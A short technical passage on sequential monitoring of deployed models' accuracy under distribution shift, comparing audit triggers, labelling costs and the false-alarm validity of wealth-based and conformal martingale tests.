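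A harmless shift can use up the labelling budget. Inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the income model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. In DC, the trigger set off requests for more than 99.7% of all labels. An operator could cap the number of extra audits per input alarm. The test would stay valid because the cap depends only on past audits, but it might miss harm that appears after the cap is reached.

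Li reports a similar problem with a trigger based on the cheap judge's scores, which detected a fall in quality only at 87–89% of the cost of having the strong judge score everything. Raising the strong judge's sampling rate as the test's own wealth grew reduced the cost to 21–28% but slowed detection. That rule is also valid, because the wealth depends only on past results. A conformal input martingale could serve as the trigger in Cao's method. Its nuisance alarms from daily cycles or bursts would cause extra audits but would not weaken the final test's false-alarm guarantee.
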